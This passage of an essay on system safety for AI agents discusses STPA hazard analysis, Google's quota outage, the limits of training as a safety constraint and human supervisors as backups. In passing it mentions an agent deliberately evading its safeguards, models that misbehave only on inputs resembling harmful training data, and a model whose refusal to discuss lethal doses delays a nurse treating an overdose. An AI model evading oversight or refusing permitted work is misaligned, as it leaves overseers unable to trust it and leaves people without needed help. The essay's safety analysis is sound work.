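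The safeguards may also fail for the same reasons as the model. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation of its work may check the code less independently. Tests and documentation the agent helped write may contain its biases. The value of c would then be lowest for the mistakes the agent is most prone to, much as two versions of a program tend to fail on the same inputs. An agent that deliberately evaded its safeguards would make the problem worse, and one of the three methods Carlucci and colleagues used assumes this does not happen.

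Adding a human supervisor may not help much. The experimental Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a safety driver, whom prosecutors later charged with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues argue that people make poor backups for automation because they become complacent when not in active control.

An agent whose actions are fast or irreversible therefore depends on its model much as an airliner over an ocean depends on its engines. Developers can reduce this dependence by designing the rest of the system carefully. For example, an agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete records, however badly its model behaves.

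### Can training enforce a safety constraint?

Developers also train models to avoid causing harm. Khlaaf would treat this aim as a requirement, because a system can meet a well-intentioned specification and still do harm. Developers therefore still have to assess the system's risks.

A model that has learned never to recommend a dangerous dose of medicine could still recommend one if its information were wrong. For example, a typing error might record a 7-kilogram baby's weight as 70 kilograms. At 10 milligrams per kilogram, the model would recommend 700 milligrams instead of 70. Its arithmetic would be correct, but, like the Mars Polar Lander's computer, it would be using wrong information. Further training would help only if it taught the model that no baby weighs 70 kilograms. Pharmacy software that compared every dose with the patient's age could block this one without relying on the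 model.

Efforts to prevent harm can also cause it. For example, a model that refuses to discuss lethal doses may delay a nurse who is treating an overdose.

Khlaaf goes too far, however, when she writes that alignment should not count as a subset of safety. When a model issues a system's commands, training the model is one way to implement a safety requirement. The trained behaviour can serve as a safety constraint if developers have derived it from a hazard in the system's actual use and measured how often it fails there. But it will sometimes fail, and the failures may be concentrated in situations that the tests did not include, as they were for the models that misbehaved only when a question resembled their harmful training examples. Where a single violation would be unacceptable, developers also need a barrier outside the model.

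### What Google's analyses found

Analysing a whole system is worth the time only if it finds hazards that component tests miss. The best evidence comes from conventional software at Google, where site reliability engineers, who keep the company's services running, have adopted STPA.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) illustrates the method with an outage in 2021. Google sets quotas on the computing resources that some internal services can use, and a program lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less than it is allowed. The program received a usage figure that was much too low for one critical service, and calculated a new quota far below what the service needed. The system waited several weeks before applying the cut so that someone could intervene, but it did not notify anyone, and the cut caused a major outage.

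The engineers had paid close attention to how the program adjusted quotas, but less to the measurements it relied on. Using STPA, they started with the safety requirement that the program must not reduce a quota below what the service currently needs, then looked for ways this requirement could be violated. The program could make a mistake, it could receive wrong information or none, its command could get lost, or the system that applies the quotas could malfunction.

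Tests of the quota program alone would not have revealed the problem, because the program responded to the wrong figure exactly as designed. But something had gone wrong in producing that figure, so better tests of the measurements might have prevented the outage. The missing notification is a better example of a flaw in the whole system, because the delay was useless unless somebody knew about the planned cut.

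Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reports that Google's first trial of the method took two engineers five months of part-time work. If Google had known earlier about the defects they found, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

This is a good result, but the incidents had already happened, so hindsight may have helped the engineers recognise the defects. The figures come from a 2021 account that Falzone wrote with Thomas, a co-author of the *STPA Handbook*. A stricter trial would use analysts who knew nothing about the incidents and compare their results with those of analysts who used another method for the same amount of time.

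Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that Google has since found hundreds of scenarios before they caused an outage, with each analysis taking a matter of engineer-weeks. It is unclear how many of these scenarios would have occurred. In an account of its training programme, Google reports that teams often leave feedback out of their designs. But the method also takes practice, and Google found that two days was too short to teach people how much detail to put in a control structure.

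Many of the losses Google wanted to prevent were outages, which are failures of reliability in the service as a whole. Google's experience is therefore good evidence for analysing the whole system, but it doesn't directly test Dobbe's claim that a reliable system can be unsafe.

### First applications to AI

Researchers have only recently begun to apply these methods to advanced AI. Mylius analysed a published scenario in which an AI company uses an agent for its own research and found organisational, human and technical causes of harm that the original safety argument had not made explicit. That argument was only a sketch, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

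Carlucci and colleagues similarly found problems in the organisation around a model, which tests of the model itself could not reveal. For example, the public documents they studied name someone who can expand an AI system's deployment, but nobody who can restrict it. A company may well have given someone this power without announcing it. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data to confirm their findings, and they expect other analysts would identify different hazards from the same documents.

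*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools that use language models to carry out safety analyses. Most of the hazards it identifies are in the software around the model. For example, a tool might fail to record a request to the model, or it might email a report that contains unresolved errors.

These studies show that analysts can find plausible hazards around an AI model, but they do not show how often those hazards lead to harm. Kroll and colleagues leave open whether STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, will also be useful for AI systems. They ask whether its tools need to change for systems whose behaviour developers specify through examples instead of step-by-step instructions. *RL-STPA* (2026) argues that analysts have to reinterpret the steps of STPA when the controller is a neural network trained by trial and error. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety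 Research Priorities* (2026) includes system safety assessment among its research topics.

Some steps should carry over easily. Analysts can work out what would happen if a controller deleted a file too early, whether that controller is a program, a person or a neural network. Explaining why a neural network would delete the file too early is harder, because analysts have no written instructions to trace.

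Analysts face a similar problem with human controllers, whom STPA has always included. But analysts can draw on long experience of the mistakes people make, and a workforce does not usually change its habits suddenly. A company can replace its AI model in a day, and Carlucci and colleagues warn that safeguards adjusted to the old model may not suit the new one. They recommend that developers check for such mismatches using their own operational records, which outsiders cannot see.
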